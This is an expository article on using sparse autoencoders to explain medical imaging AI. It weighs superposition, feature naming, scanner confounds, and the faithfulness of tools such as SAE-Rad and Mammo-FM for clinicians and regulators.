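# Sparse autoencoders as explanation tools for medical and regulated AI

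## What a sparse autoencoder does and what counts as an explanation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a sum of a few simpler parts, called features, drawn from a list of thousands. AI safety researchers began using the method in 2023 to find out what language models compute. Since 2024, other groups have applied it to models that read pathology slides, chest X-rays and mammograms, where doctors and regulators often want to know why a model gave its answer. Some researchers want to show the features to clinicians as reasons. Others would use them only to catch a model relying on the wrong thing, and some critics think hospitals would do better with clinical trials or simpler models. Much of this disagreement depends on what a feature is and what it would take for one to explain anything.

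### From a slide to a list of numbers

PathAI's *Introducing PLUTO-4*, a company post about its newest pathology model, explains that digital pathology tools commonly work in two stages. A general-purpose encoder first turns the image into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Smaller specialised models then use the embedding to classify tissue or tell cell types apart. The encoder is a foundation model, meaning a large model trained on broad data whose output many narrower tools use.

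The encoder is usually a vision transformer. It cuts the image into small squares, converts each square into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a series of layers that update each one with information from the others. A scanned slide is far too large to process whole, so software first cuts it into patches and the encoder turns each patch into its own vector. In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) represent each patch of prostate tissue with 768 numbers and then average over the patches. A chest X-ray is small enough to process whole. The SAE in *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* takes the class token as its input, an extra vector that the encoder uses to summarize the whole image.

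The second stage can be very simple. Witte and colleagues use little more than a weighted sum to predict whether prostate cancer will return within five years. Every step of the arithmetic is visible, but it doesn't explain the prediction because nobody knows what the numbers being summed represent.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

An obvious way to interpret the numbers is to take them one at a time, collect the images that raise each one, and look for what those images have in common. Sometimes this works, but often the images fall into several unrelated groups, and the unit producing the number seems to respond to all of them. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic, and a unit that responds to a single concept monosemantic.

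*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), written mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, proposed an explanation called superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has numbers to store them in. It can do this if each feature is a direction in the space of possible activity instead of a single number. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, but the number of directions at *almost* right angles grows exponentially with n. Because these directions overlap slightly, an active feature makes others look slightly active too, which is called interference. If each feature is rare, two are seldom active at the same time, so interference stays low.

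"Toy Models of Superposition" demonstrates superposition in a small network that had to represent five features of unequal importance with two numbers. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon, so neither number stood for a single feature.

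How far this carries over to large models is less settled than the popularity of SAEs might suggest. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what to generalise from their own results. Four years later, in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition as a hypothesis. They point out that neurons can become polysemantic even when there is room for every feature, and that SAE-like methods can find readable features where there is no superposition. So finding readable SAE features does not by itself prove that the encoder stored its concepts in superposition.

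### Encoder, decoder and loss

If the hypothesis is roughly right, a large collection of slides contains many concepts, but any one patch contains only a few. It should then be possible to find a list of directions such that every embedding is close to a sum of a handful of them. Neuroscientists and signal-processing researchers studied this problem decades ago as sparse dictionary learning. An SAE addresses it using a network with one hidden layer.

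The encoder takes an embedding x and computes an activation for every feature:

z = ReLU(Ax + b)

Training sets the values of A and b, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so a feature is either off or on to some positive degree. The list z is usually longer than x. Witte and colleagues go from 768 numbers to 3,840 features. The decoder then tries to rebuild the embedding from the activations:

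x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c

Here dᵢ is the direction that belongs to feature i, and c is a constant offset. Training adjusts everything to make the following loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets the penalty per unit of activation. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used this loss with one matrix for both encoder and decoder. The goal is a small number of active features, but the loss penalizes total activation because a count changes in jumps, which gives gradient-based training no slope to follow. Researchers normally hold every direction at length 1. Otherwise, the network could halve all its activations, double the length of all its directions, and rebuild the same embedding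 at half the penalty.

The network receives embeddings without labels such as "plasma cell" and produces numbered features without names. A person, or more often a language model, later names each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call the number a feature and the description in words a concept. The distinction is easy to miss when a screen shows the two together, as in "pleural effusion: 0.8".

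The penalty also shrinks every feature's activation. For an embedding that consists of exactly one unit of one feature, the loss at activation a is (1 − a)² + λa, which is smallest at a = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the activation is 0.9 instead of 1. TopK SAEs avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty, keeping only the k largest activations and setting all others to zero. Matryoshka SAEs train several nested dictionaries of increasing size and require each to reconstruct the embedding by itself, so that general features stay among the early entries as more specific ones are added.

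None of these versions rebuilds the original perfectly. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activity in one layer of a small language model with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose from 25 to 40. They also varied the penalty and found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no setting that was clearly right. They cautiously took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break a model's activity into sparse parts.

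### One embedding, two accounts

A case with two dimensions makes the difficulty concrete. Let an embedding have just two numbers, and let the SAE have three features with these directions:

- plasma cells, (1, 0)
- lymphocytes, (0, 1)
- scanner tint, (0.6, 0.8)

Plasma cells and lymphocytes are both immune cells. Scanner tint is the colour cast a particular machine leaves on an image. All three directions have length 1, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. If an image has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), we can rebuild it without error in two ways.

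| Account of the embedding | Activations | Squared error | Total activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cell types | plasma cells 0.6, lymphocytes 0.8 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Scanner artefact | scanner tint 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The errors are equal, so scanner tint has the lower loss because its penalty is 1.0λ rather than 1.4λ. This is true whatever was on the slide. A patch crowded with immune cells and a nearly empty patch from a tinted scanner can produce the same embedding, and the SAE must then give both the same features because the embedding is its only input. A TopK SAE with k = 1 would also use scanner tint, because no single cell feature rebuilds the embedding, but with k = 2 the two accounts tie.

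This example uses numbers chosen to make the scanner direction line up exactly with a common mixture of cells. A real embedding has hundreds of dimensions, so the two need not line up so exactly. But Elhage and colleagues describe the general problem, in which one activation vector can have several possible reconstructions when more features are present together than superposition can handle.

The SAE could learn the same third direction without any scanner tint. Suppose plasma cells and lymphocytes kept turning up together in a ratio of three to four, as they might in inflamed tissue. The SAE would again learn the direction (0.6, 0.8), because doing so lowers the penalty from 1.4 to 1.0. The feature would be numerically identical to the scanner feature, but a sensible name for it would be "inflammation". Medical data can make such mix-ups more likely. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain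 and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes the problem in The Cancer Genome Atlas, one of the largest public slide collections, where each source code stands for one institution paired with one type of cancer, so the code identifies the disease group. In data like that, the look of a hospital's slides and the look of a tumour occur together, and the penalty favours merging them into one feature.

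### The first pathology SAE

Le, Shen and colleagues at PathAI were the first to apply an SAE to pathology, in *Interpretability analysis on a pathology foundation model reveals biologically relevant embeddings* (2024), which they called a preliminary investigation. They ran 1.1 million patches through a small vision transformer that PathAI had trained on pathology images, then trained an SAE to expand each 384-number embedding into 3,072 features.

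They then tested whether single features tracked anything a pathologist would recognise, by comparing them with counts of different cell types in each patch. One feature correlated with the number of plasma cells at 0.7, and another with the number of lymphocytes at 0.63. If these are ordinary linear correlations, the plasma cell feature accounts for about half of the variation in the count, and the lymphocyte feature for about 40%. This is impressive for a network trained without cell labels, but well short of the accuracy needed to count cells.

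When Le and colleagues repeated the analysis on DINO, an encoder trained without labels on ordinary photographs, they did not find the same cell-type features. So the correlation with plasma cells depends on the pathology training and isn't just a result of having 3,072 features to choose from.

A weakness that is harder to dismiss is that the cell counts came from another PathAI model, not from people counting cells. If both models respond to the same irrelevant cue, their agreement will look like evidence that the feature tracks real biology. A correlation with plasma cells also doesn't show that a feature detects them, because a feature for inflamed tissue full of plasma cells would produce the same correlation.

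The team also reported that the features became robust to scanner type, but this test covered only the five features already linked to cell types. It does not show what the other 3,067 features represented, and any scanner feature the SAE had learned would be among them.

Later work suggests that pathology encoders still carry scanner information. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues, 2025) compared several encoders on tissue from multiple scanners and found that they still had scanner bias. The PathoROB benchmark, cited in *Contrastive fine-tuning*, covered 20 models and 34 medical centres and found persistent sensitivity to non-biological differences.

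Witte and colleagues tried to find the SAE features that reflect which scanner produced an image. Using images of the same prostate tissue from two scanners, they trained a simple classifier to identify the scanner from the SAE features, then set the features that best identified it to zero before predicting relapse. They measured the chance that the model ranks a patient who relapsed above one who did not, where 50% is guessing. On the two scanners that the SAE had seen, removing 256 features raised this from 69.3% to 69.6%. On four unfamiliar ways of preparing or scanning the tissue, the same removal gave 61.0%, slightly below the 61.4% of the plain embedding with no SAE. The figure reached 62.2% only after they removed 3,500 of the 3,840 features. The method can therefore find some scanner features, but the gains are small, and having to remove nine-tenths of the features suggests that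 the scanner's influence is spread widely among them.

The PathAI work reappeared at a 2025 workshop with the same main findings and a more careful title, *Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model*. The abstract now describes how the cell features develop through the encoder's layers, with robustness to the scanner appearing in the late layers. It also adds a sentence on the limits of SAEs and the work still needed for "complete monosemanticity". Other groups have since built larger catalogues. *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models* (Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues, 2026) presents an atlas of concepts from pathology encoders. In the study behind *Histoscope*, a 2026 tool for inspecting SAE features, pathologists judged 82% of the feature panels they saw to be monosemantic.

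### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what the model computed, and *plausible* if its reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. If a pathologist agrees that a feature shows plasma cells, whether that makes the feature an explanation of the model's output depends on which of these properties we require.

The toy embedding shows how an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose a downstream model adds the two numbers, so that (0.6, 0.8) gets a score of 1.4, and that this score means "inflamed". A pathologist would probably accept "plasma cells and lymphocytes" as the explanation, while "scanner tint" would sound like a malfunction. But if the slide was nearly empty and the scanner had tinted the image, "scanner tint" is the faithful explanation.

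An active feature may also have no effect on the output. If the downstream model's weights are instead 0.8 and −0.6, the score for the same embedding is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The score stays at zero however strong the scanner tint becomes, even though the feature is active and its name may be accurate. A list of active features therefore describes what the embedding contains without showing which features affect the decision.

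The standard way to test whether a feature drives a model's behaviour is to change the feature and see how the output changes. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, argue that a correlation between a feature's activity and a human concept is not enough to show that the concept drives behaviour. They encode an image, change one feature, decode, and compare the outputs. If a feature seems to stand for blue plumage, suppressing it should change which bird species the model names. The SAE never rebuilds the original exactly, so they also add the leftover error back in to ensure that any change in the output comes from the edited feature alone. Cunningham and colleagues had earlier run a similar test on text. Removing a feature that was active on apostrophes mainly made the model less likely to write "s" next,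 as expected for an apostrophe feature.

Removing a feature gives much stronger evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't show that the feature's name is correct. In the model that adds the two numbers, removing scanner tint drops the embedding to (0, 0) and the score from 1.4 to 0. Under the other account, removing both cell features has the same effect. The experiment proves that the output depends on the direction (0.6, 0.8), but not what that direction means. To find that out, someone has to change the world outside the model, for example by scanning the same piece of tissue on a second machine to see whether the feature changes. Paired images like those of Witte and colleagues make this possible, but most datasets don't include them.

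### Who the explanation is for

Which property matters more depends on who needs the explanation, and the people who developed SAEs for language models had developers and safety researchers in mind. Elhage and colleagues wanted to list every feature in a model, because someone with the full list could make claims about all of its behaviour, including dangers that nobody had thought to test for. Cunningham and colleagues adopted this ambitious goal under the name "enumerative safety". A complete list of features would help researchers explain everything the model computes, and so guarantee that it would never do something dangerous, such as deceive its users.

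Such a guarantee requires a dictionary with no gaps, because the dangerous part could be in whatever the dictionary misses. The rise in perplexity from 25 to 40 means that this dictionary missed something the language model was using. Cunningham and colleagues called the guarantee a dream and their method a step towards it. Some researchers have since lowered their expectations of SAEs. Peng and colleagues report that the interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave SAEs lower priority after two large evaluations in which the method failed to beat simple baselines at detecting and steering known concepts.

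A developer of a medical model needs much less than a complete list. Developers have the model, the data and time to experiment, and they want the explanation so that they can fix something. For example, they might find a feature that responds to the type of scanner, remove it, and measure the model's performance again. A rough description such as "feature 2,117 is more active on scanner B" is enough, even if it doesn't sound convincing. If the description is wrong, the next experiment has a fair chance of showing that.

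Regulators and auditors have to judge a model that someone else built, often from documents the builder supplied, and for every patient the device will be used on. They would use an explanation as evidence for or against a claim, such as that a device does not base its output on which scanner was used, or to reconstruct what went wrong after an incident. For these purposes, whatever the law requires, an explanation has to be faithful and repeatable by an outsider. Barez and colleagues count instability between training runs among the known failures of SAEs, which makes repeatability a problem.

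Clinicians and patients see the model's outputs one at a time. The clinician has perhaps a few minutes to decide whether to act on the result, order another test or overrule it. The patient may want to know whether to accept a treatment or ask for a second opinion. Neither can use a list of 3,072 features, so someone has to pick out a few and put them into words. *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* does this by combining the descriptions of the features that are active on an image into a radiology report.

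Clinicians and patients cannot remove a feature and rerun the model, but they can judge whether an explanation is plausible, meaning that it fits what they see and already believe. This test will catch some errors, such as "pleural effusion" on a scan that plainly has none, but it will miss an explanation that fits the image and had nothing to do with the output. For example, if a slide is full of plasma cells and lymphocytes, a pathologist who reads "plasma cells and lymphocytes" as the explanation cannot tell that the model was responding to the slide's tint.

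## The case for sparse features as explanations for clinicians

The argument for showing features to clinicians starts from trust. A doctor who acts on a model's output has to answer for the result, and it is hard to rely on a model that can't be questioned. Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026) make this case in *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a paper in JMIR AI that is mainly about language models and mentions images only in passing. They write that there is "no established mechanism to validate the decision-making process" of these models, and that this hinders the trust needed for full clinical adoption. *CXR-LanIC* (Tang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) makes the same case for models that diagnose from chest X-rays, as does *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*,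 a study of the report-writing model MAIRA-2.

Metzger and colleagues compare the problem to medical training. An examiner who hears only a student's final diagnosis can't tell sound reasoning from a lucky guess, so medical teachers also ask how the student reached it. SAEs might let doctors examine a model in the same way.

An explanation doesn't have to be complete to be useful. A radiologist who sees only a cancer risk of 0.74 has no stated reason to check. If the explanation names a feature such as "mass in the left breast", the radiologist can look for the mass in the image, and has good reason to discount the score if it isn't there. Named features would break one opaque output into several small claims, each of which a clinician could check in seconds. I think this is the most attractive part of the case for sparse features, but it depends on the named features being the ones that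 produced the score.

### What heatmaps leave out

Radiologists already have a kind of explanation, the saliency map, which colours the parts of an image that influenced the output. In *Beyond Explainability*, the radiology resident Bardia Khosravi explains that the map doesn't show what the model responded to in those parts. If a model estimates the risk of complications after a hip replacement and the map highlights the hip joint, the model may have responded to the width of the joint space, the shape of the femoral head or how well the socket covers it. The map looks the same in all three cases. Khosravi also cites research in which saliency maps looked equally convincing for untrained networks with random weights.

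Other common methods have a similar gap. LIME and SHAP change the inputs and measure how the output changes, so they can show which inputs mattered but reveal little about how the model processed them. A language model can also write out its reasoning, but Metzger and colleagues warn that this gives no reliable insight into what information the model actually used. SAE features seem to fill this gap because they come from the model's internal activity and have descriptions in words.

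Khosravi's most persuasive example involves text instead of images. Researchers at Anthropic gave a language model the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with pain in the upper right abdomen, high blood pressure and mildly raised liver enzymes, and asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about. Its answer was visual disturbances. The researchers found an active feature for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that can affect vision. When they suppressed that feature, the answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits a problem with the bile ducts. The feature's name implied that suppressing it would change the answer in a specific way, and it did, which is much better evidence for the name than a list of inputs that seem to match it.

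Metzger and colleagues also give a hypothetical medical example, in which a model concludes that a patient has acute heart failure. Its active features include "interstitial edema" (fluid in the lung tissue) and "cardiomegaly on chest x-ray" (an enlarged heart), which raise suspicion but don't confirm the diagnosis. If features for an abnormal blood marker and a weakly pumping heart are also active, the conclusion looks better supported.

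They call SAEs "post hoc auditing tools rather than clinical validation tools" and say that following features through several layers does not faithfully reconstruct the model's reasoning. But they also suggest showing the features to clinicians inside the electronic health record, as a flowchart or a plain-language explanation. I find these positions hard to reconcile, because an auditor can investigate an active feature further, but a busy clinician will probably take it as the reason for the model's output.

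### From an X-ray to a written report

SAE-Rad, the system Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues (2024) built in *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*, does more than list features. It turns them into the "findings" section of a radiology report, a document clinicians read every day.

"An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features" applies an SAE to Rad-DINO, a vision transformer trained on chest X-rays. The SAE expands Rad-DINO's class token from 768 numbers into 49,152 features. Abdulaal and colleagues trained the SAE on 239,931 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of X-rays and radiologists' reports from a Boston hospital. An average X-ray activates 13.6 features, close to the 15 in the title. Some features match diseases, such as bowel obstruction or fluid around one lung. Others match deep brain stimulators, orthopaedic screws or piercings. Nobody had to list these categories in advance, which is an advantage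 over a classifier with a fixed set of labels.

The next step is to name each feature. Software finds the ten X-rays that activate the feature most and collects the radiologists' reports on them. It then sends the reports, without the X-rays, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, with instructions to work out what the reports have in common.

Abdulaal and colleagues print in full one of Claude's answers, in which the feature's name is more specific than the evidence supports. Claude names the feature as an enlarged heart *together with* an abnormal aorta, "particularly tortuosity and calcification". By Claude's own notes, eight of the ten reports mention an enlarged heart or heart outline (it counts seven), but only five mention an abnormal aorta, and the other five don't mention the aorta at all. Two mention neither. The prompt encourages this kind of answer because it asks for the most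 precise description possible and tells Claude to join elements with "and" but to avoid "or". Large hearts and calcified aortas are both common in old age, so the feature might respond to something else about elderly chests, and the ten reports don't show whether it does.

Human experts would not necessarily name features better. Metzger and colleagues imagine a feature that is active on "chest pain", "ST segment" and "troponin", which one physician might name "myocardial infarction" and another "unstable angina". A raised troponin level separates the two diagnoses, so the choice of name would matter to a cardiologist. Metzger and colleagues suggest recording the range of names that several experts give and showing the disagreement to users. SAE-Rad has only one name per feature, given by one language model.

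To report on a new X-ray, the system sends Claude a second prompt with the reason for the examination, up to three of the patient's past reports, and the names of the active features. Each feature has an importance score between 0 and 1 that reflects how active it is. From this, Claude must write a paragraph of no more than five or six sentences. The prompt includes a warning that some feature descriptions "may be inaccurate or only loosely related" to the X-ray, and an instruction to resolve conflicts by importance score or majority.

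### How good the reports are

Abdulaal and colleagues compared SAE-Rad with CheXagent, a public model trained on 1.1 million scans, and with MAIRA-2, the best report generator at the time. They ran CheXagent themselves and took MAIRA-2's scores from its developers, who had not released the model. As a baseline, they copied the report of the most similar X-ray in the training set.

| System | RadFact F1 | F1 on 14 common findings | BLEU-4 |
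|---|---|---|---|
| Copied report | 30.0 | 25.5 | 3.1 |
| CheXagent | 36.9 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
| SAE-Rad | 37.2 | 34.3 | 1.9 |
| MAIRA-2 | 50.4 | 41.6 | 23.1 |

RadFact uses a language model to check what fraction of the generated report's sentences follow from the human report, and what fraction of the human report's sentences follow from the generated one. F1 combines the two fractions. The next column measures agreement on 14 standard observations. BLEU-4 measures shared wording, and SAE-Rad scores poorly on it because it was not trained to imitate the hospital's style.

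SAE-Rad roughly ties with CheXagent on RadFact, clearly beats it on the 14 findings, and trails MAIRA-2 on every measure. That is a respectable result for a system that represents each image with about 14 named features. Its estimated training cost was $3.25, against $4,000 for MAIRA-2, although the lower figure is unlikely to include the 49,152 requests to Claude for feature names. The scores date from 2024 and compare SAE-Rad with other systems of that year, so its current ranking is unclear. Later radiology work has used SAEs for other purposes. For example, *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (2026) uses them to steer medical vision-language models.

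Part of the score comes from the patient's file instead of the image. In a smaller test on 60 X-rays, with an earlier version of the prompts, SAE-Rad scored 32.7 on RadFact from the features alone, 35.2 with the reason for the examination added, and 38.5 with past reports added as well. Nearly all of this 5.8-point gain was in recall, meaning the reports left out less. The gain is far larger than the 0.3-point difference between SAE-Rad and CheXagent in the main comparison.

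The human reports are imperfect too. In one case, SAE-Rad described a dialysis catheter that was visible on the X-ray but missing from the radiologist's report. RadFact counts such a sentence as an error, so Abdulaal and colleagues think its scores may understate SAE-Rad's accuracy.

A radiologist in training also graded the reports. The radiologist saw ten X-rays, each with three reports (from SAE-Rad, CheXagent and the copying baseline), without knowing which system had produced which. Of the 165 sentences in these 30 reports, the radiologist edited or deleted 132, or 80%. The rate was 76% for SAE-Rad, 80% for the baseline and 84% for CheXagent. The radiologist judged three of SAE-Rad's errors clinically significant, compared with five for the baseline and eight for CheXagent.

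With one reader and ten X-rays, a difference between three and five errors could easily be chance. Even from a larger study of this design, we would learn little about SAE-Rad as an explanation, because the radiologist graded the finished reports without judging the features behind them. The study provides no evidence on whether seeing "pleural effusion" as an active feature would help anyone spot a mistake.

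### Which parts are faithful

Abdulaal and colleagues worry that ordinary report generators produce text that doesn't match what the image encoder computed. They describe SAE-Rad as "verifiably faithful" to the encoder and say this should make automated reports more trustworthy.

Unlike an ordinary report generator, SAE-Rad writes each report from a list of named features. The report-writing prompt contains no image, so all of Claude's information about the current X-ray comes from that list. The features are therefore part of how the report is produced, rather than an explanation added afterwards. If the report mentions a pacemaker that isn't there, a developer can look for a pacemaker feature in the list and inspect the ten X-rays used to name it.

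But the claim covers several steps, and the later steps have weaker checks. Measured against the encoder, the SAE's features account for 84.3% of the variation in Rad-DINO's class tokens. The other 15.7% never reaches the report, and it could include information about a rare finding.

Abdulaal and colleagues checked the feature names mainly by editing images. They trained a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce an X-ray from a class token. They then took a real X-ray's token, set one feature to a high value or to zero, added back the SAE's leftover error, and generated an image from the result. Turning up the pacemaker feature added a pacemaker, and turning it down removed the device. A second feature controlled heart enlargement in the same way. The difference between the two images also shows which part of the chest the feature corresponds to, and the team suggests using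 this to link each sentence of a report to a part of the image.

This is good evidence for those two names, and better than ten matching reports, because it starts from the direction in the embedding. But it covers only two of 49,152 features, and the team picked them after looking through the images that activate them most. The generator also learned from the same collection of X-rays, so it will draw whatever usually accompanies a direction. If a feature tracked old age, and older patients in the collection tended to have large hearts, the generator might well draw a large heart.

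The experiment offers no comparable check for the other features. When SAE-Rad writes that a patient has "linear opacities", the phrase summarizes what radiologists wrote about ten other people whose X-rays activated the same feature. It may describe this patient accurately, but the match between the words and what the encoder detects is an assumption.

Claude's final paragraph is even further removed from the X-ray. One printed report ends by mentioning the patient's history of melanoma, a skin cancer. A chest X-ray can't show that someone once had melanoma, so the phrase presumably came from the past reports or the reason for the examination. Other reports describe a finding as "unchanged from previous studies", although the SAE received only the current image. A reader can't tell which parts of the paragraph came from the X-ray, which from the patient's file and which from Claude's attempt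 to reconcile them.

To reduce computation, Abdulaal and colleagues suggest using a short program instead of a second language model to join the feature descriptions into a report. This would also make the report easier to trace, because each sentence would belong to one feature and a radiologist could look up where it came from. The prose would be clumsy, and the explanation would still depend on the accuracy of the feature descriptions.

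SAE-Rad's reports also can't explain a diagnosis, because Rad-DINO, the image encoder, produces an embedding rather than a diagnosis. At most, a report can be faithful to that summary of the image. It can describe what the encoder encoded, but not why some other model gave the patient a high risk score, which is the question that matters to many clinicians.

### Scans that come without reports

SAE-Rad requires a written report for every training image. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, tried to remove this requirement. They similarly hold that clinicians need to justify their decisions, catch a model's failures and document their reasoning. They trained SAEs on embeddings of 909,873 two-dimensional slices from 1,844 CT and MRI scans of many parts of the body. The embeddings came from BiomedParse, an encoder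 trained on biomedical images, and DINOv3, a general-purpose encoder. As a control, they also used a copy of BiomedParse with random weights.

The SAEs captured up to 94.1% of the variation in BiomedParse's embeddings (R² = 0.941) and up to 84.1% in DINOv3's (R² = 0.841). In a control with random weights, R² still reached 0.915, although the resulting features were of little use for recognising anatomy. Wesp and colleagues conclude that good reconstruction is weak evidence that features are meaningful. The same caution applies to SAE-Rad's 84.3%.

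More strikingly, ten features recovered up to 87.8% of the full embedding's performance at classifying anatomy. If ten features carry most of the useful information, a clinician could read them all. But the percentage seems to be a ratio of two AUC scores (the chance of ranking a positive image above a negative one), which would overstate how much the features keep, because guessing already scores 0.5. BiomedParse's full embedding scored 0.907, so 87.8% of that is about 0.80, and guessing alone would recover 55%. Measured from the level of guessing, the ten features keep (0.80 − 0.5) / (0.907 − 0.5), or a little under three-quarters of what the embedding adds. I still think that is a good result for ten numbers out of 1,536.

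The ten numbers mostly capture which part of the body a slice shows, which clinicians rarely need help recognising. The collection covers normal anatomy but no pathological cases, so the study can't show whether a handful of features would be enough to describe a tumour or an early pneumonia.

Wesp and colleagues had no reports to summarise, so they used MedGemma, a medical model that reads both images and text, to name features. They gave it five images that strongly activated a feature, along with details such as scan type, organs present and patient demographics. They then gave a separate run of the same model those images and five candidate descriptions, and asked it to pick the right one. It ranked the true description first for 83 of 100 DINOv3 features and 70 of 100 BiomedParse features, while random guessing would average 20.

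This result shows that the descriptions carry information, but the test was easy. It used only the 100 features that scored highest for responding to a single concept. The wrong answers were descriptions of other features, so a description as broad as "CT of the abdomen" could be chosen if the alternatives were about brains and knees. The judge also saw the same images used to generate the description. Wesp and colleagues say that evaluation by human experts is an important next step.

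Feature names can also be used in reverse, to find images from a text description. Wesp and colleagues asked for "Axial CT of the abdomen and retroperitoneum in an elderly patient". A language model chose the features whose names matched the request, and the system searched for scans with a similar pattern of feature activity. With DINOv3's features, it returned abdominal CT slices. With BiomedParse's, it returned chest images because no feature was specific to abdominal CT. The system did not resolve the patient's age with either model. This was a single query, so it shows that the method can work but not how often it does.

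DINOv3 gave the cleaner features, which is a little surprising given that it had no special training in medicine. Le and colleagues had found the reverse in pathology, where an earlier DINO model lacked the cell-type features of an encoder trained on slides. This difference may be because organs, unlike plasma cells, are large shapes with clear edges, much like the objects in everyday photographs. If so, which encoder is easiest to explain may depend on what the clinician wants to see.

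### Explaining a diagnosis

CXR-LanIC tries to explain why a model reached a particular diagnosis, which SAE-Rad does not. Tang and colleagues first trained a classifier to detect five conditions on chest X-rays, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. They then trained 100 transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict one part of a model's activity from another instead of reconstructing their own input. They kept about 5,000 of the 1.5 million candidate features. A weighted sum of 20 to 50 of these features predicts each condition, so anyone can see how much each feature contributed.

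The design is appealing because the features in the explanation are the ones that determine the output. The paper gives examples such as "blunting of costophrenic angle", but the 5,000 features had no descriptions when Tang and colleagues wrote it. They plan to name the features with a language model and have radiologists do a check on 100 cases.

A more serious problem is that each transcoder receives the X-ray's embedding joined to an embedding of the radiologist's report on that X-ray. The labels for the five conditions also come from the report. A feature that seems to detect fluid around the lungs may therefore be responding to the words "pleural effusion" in the report. In that case, the explanation only repeats the radiologist's finding. An X-ray that nobody has read yet would have no report to use.

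### Explaining a breast cancer risk score

*Mammo-FM* (Ghosh, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) presents the most complete attempt at explaining a prediction to a clinician. The model is a foundation model for mammograms, trained on 821,326 images from 140,677 patients. It has one encoder for images and another for text. Training pulls the embedding of a mammogram towards the embedding of its report, so an image and a sentence that describes it should have similar embeddings. The method uses this similarity to find the words for its explanations.

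The risk scores come from a second model, built on top of the image encoder, that estimates the chance of breast cancer over the next one to five years. Ghosh and colleagues trained it to imitate MIRAI, an established risk model whose internal features are hard to interpret. The imitation is nearly as accurate, with an AUC of 0.85 on patients from Boston, compared with 0.87 for MIRAI. On two outside datasets, its AUCs were 0.80 and 0.79, compared with 0.83 and 0.80 for MIRAI. A hospital that used the imitation would therefore get an explanation with little loss of accuracy. But the explanation applies only to the imitation, so a hospital that uses MIRAI itself still wouldn't know why MIRAI gave a patient a high score.

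Ghosh and colleagues explain a score by dividing the mammogram into a grid of 48 by 29 patches and using an SAE to turn each patch's 2,048 numbers into 16,384 features. They then work out how much each feature contributes to the risk using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. The calculation switches features on one at a time in a random order and records how much each one changes the risk. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over many orders.

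To see why the order matters, suppose a model has two features, "mass" and "calcification". The risk is 0.1 with neither, 0.3 with only the mass, 0.2 with only the calcification, and 0.6 with both.

| Order | Added by mass | Added by calcification |
|---|---|---|
| Mass first | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Calcification first | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The two values add up to 0.5, the rise from 0.1 to 0.6. With 16,384 features, nobody can try every order, so Ghosh and colleagues average over 100 random orders.

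The system then makes a heatmap for each of the features with the highest values, showing how active the feature is in every patch. Like other heatmaps, it shows a location without identifying what is there. To describe a feature in words, the system measures how similar the image's embedding is to each sentence in the patient's radiology report, then sets that feature to zero and measures again. The sentence whose similarity drops the most becomes the feature's description.

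In the main example, MIRAI gives a woman a one-year risk of 0.74. The feature that contributes most is active over a mass in her left breast, and the matching sentence is "Mass in the left breast needs additional imaging". A radiologist would understandably like this explanation because it gives a risk score, a location and a plain reason, and all three agree.

Ghosh and colleagues use the word "causal" for both the ranking of features and the match with a sentence. For the ranking, the word fairly describes the model, because they change the features and measure how the score changes. The experiment doesn't test what causes cancer, so "risk" in their phrase "the neurons most causally linked to breast cancer risk" has to mean the model's output. The experiment also runs on the SAE's reconstruction of the image. The team confirmed that the reconstruction works almost as well as the original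 for finding masses and calcifications, but their reported comparison does not include the risk score.

Removing the feature has a causal effect on the similarity between the image and the sentence. A separate experiment measured the effect on risk. Together, the experiments show that one feature influences both quantities, but they don't show that what the sentence describes raised the risk.

If the top feature responded to a scanner's brightness, much like the scanner tint on the pathology slide, the system would still choose a sentence, because one sentence will always show the largest drop. Radiologists don't write about scanner brightness in their reports, so the system might well choose the sentence about the mass.

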